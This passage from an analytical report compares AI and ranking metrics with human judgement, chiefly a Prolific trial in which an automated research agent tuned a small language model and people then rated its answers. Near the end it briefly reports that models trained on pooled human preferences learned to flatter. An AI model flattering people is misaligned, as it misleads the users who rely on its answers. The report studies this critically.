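|---|---|---|---|
| "Worth your time" in political ranking | Facebook | 15 days | Another proxy (views of misinformation) |
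| Negative feedback in ranking | Facebook | Not given | Users' judgement of posts, and inflammatory content |
| Reels interest survey | Meta | Not given | Survey ratings and engagement |
| Intent to return | Meta | 14 days | Another proxy (visits, likes, complaints) |
| Twitter audit | University researchers | One moment per session | Users' judgement of tweets |
| YouTube buttons | Mozilla | Nearly 7 months | Another proxy (similarity to rejected videos) |
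| Meaningful social interactions | Facebook | Up to 6 months | Users' reported satisfaction and well-being |

Among the tests in the table, the only ones that lasted for months and asked people about their own experience were Facebook's, and those tested a change of metric rather than a human component. No test combines outside researchers, several months of use and people's judgement of what the system showed them.

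### A trial with an automated researcher

Outside social media, one trial compared a tuning metric directly with human preferences. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, ran the trial and calls the set-up "deliberately small". It used Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent described in the first section, to improve a language model with only 360 million parameters by direct preference optimisation. The metric was how often the trained model agreed with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better, on pairs kept out of training. An untrained model scores 50%.

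Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* describes how the agent ran 50 experiments on its own and never got above 50%. A researcher then asked it to review its attempts and find what was missing. The agent proposed training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and using only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Both resulting recipes did much better on the metric. After that, 305 people compared the five models' answers to 50 prompts, giving 1,507 ratings.

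| Recipe | Metric | Preferred to the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, early version | 46.4% | 52.7% (44–61%) |
| Agent alone, best version | 49.2% | 52.1% (43–61%) |
| After the researcher's question, small add-on | 62.8% | 66.4% (58–74%) |
| After the researcher's question, larger add-on | 64.8% | 59.7% (51–68%) |

The recipes that followed the researcher's question clearly beat the untrained model and the agent's early version. But Prolific's data doesn't support its claim that people preferred the small add-on to the larger one, which the metric ranked first. Prolific emphasises this disagreement and says it reversed the choice of which model to release. When people compared the two directly, the larger add-on won 62 times and the small one 57 times, with 31 ties. An overall ranking based on all the comparisons puts the small add-on ahead, but its scores imply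 that people would choose it only about 51% of the time. Confirming a lean as slight as 62 to 57 would take about 4,400 answers, not counting ties.

A more interesting disagreement, which gets less attention, is that a large gain on the metric produced no clear gain in human preference. The two later recipes scored 14 to 16 points higher on the metric than the agent's best version. Yet in direct comparisons with that version, people chose the small add-on 51% of the time and the larger one 46% of the time, neither distinguishable from an even split. With about 150 ratings for each pair of models, a moderate preference could have gone unnoticed, so this too is only a hint.

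The human ratings also have limits. The three people who judged each pair often disagreed. One prompt asked for a child's explanation of why ice floats, and the recipe with the higher metric score produced an answer in which ice molecules reach the speed of sound. All three raters sensibly preferred the other answer, which said that ice floats "because it's made of ice". Prolific's larger project, summarised on Prolific's *Writing* page, found that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that models trained on their pooled preferences still learned to flatter.

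Prolific sells access to human raters and supplied the raters for this trial, so it has a commercial reason to find them useful. The trial also doesn't isolate what the researcher contributed. Prolific describes that contribution as about five minutes of steering, and the question was so general that a script could have sent it after every 50 experiments. A comparison run with such a script would show whether the agent needed a person or only a prompt to look elsewhere.
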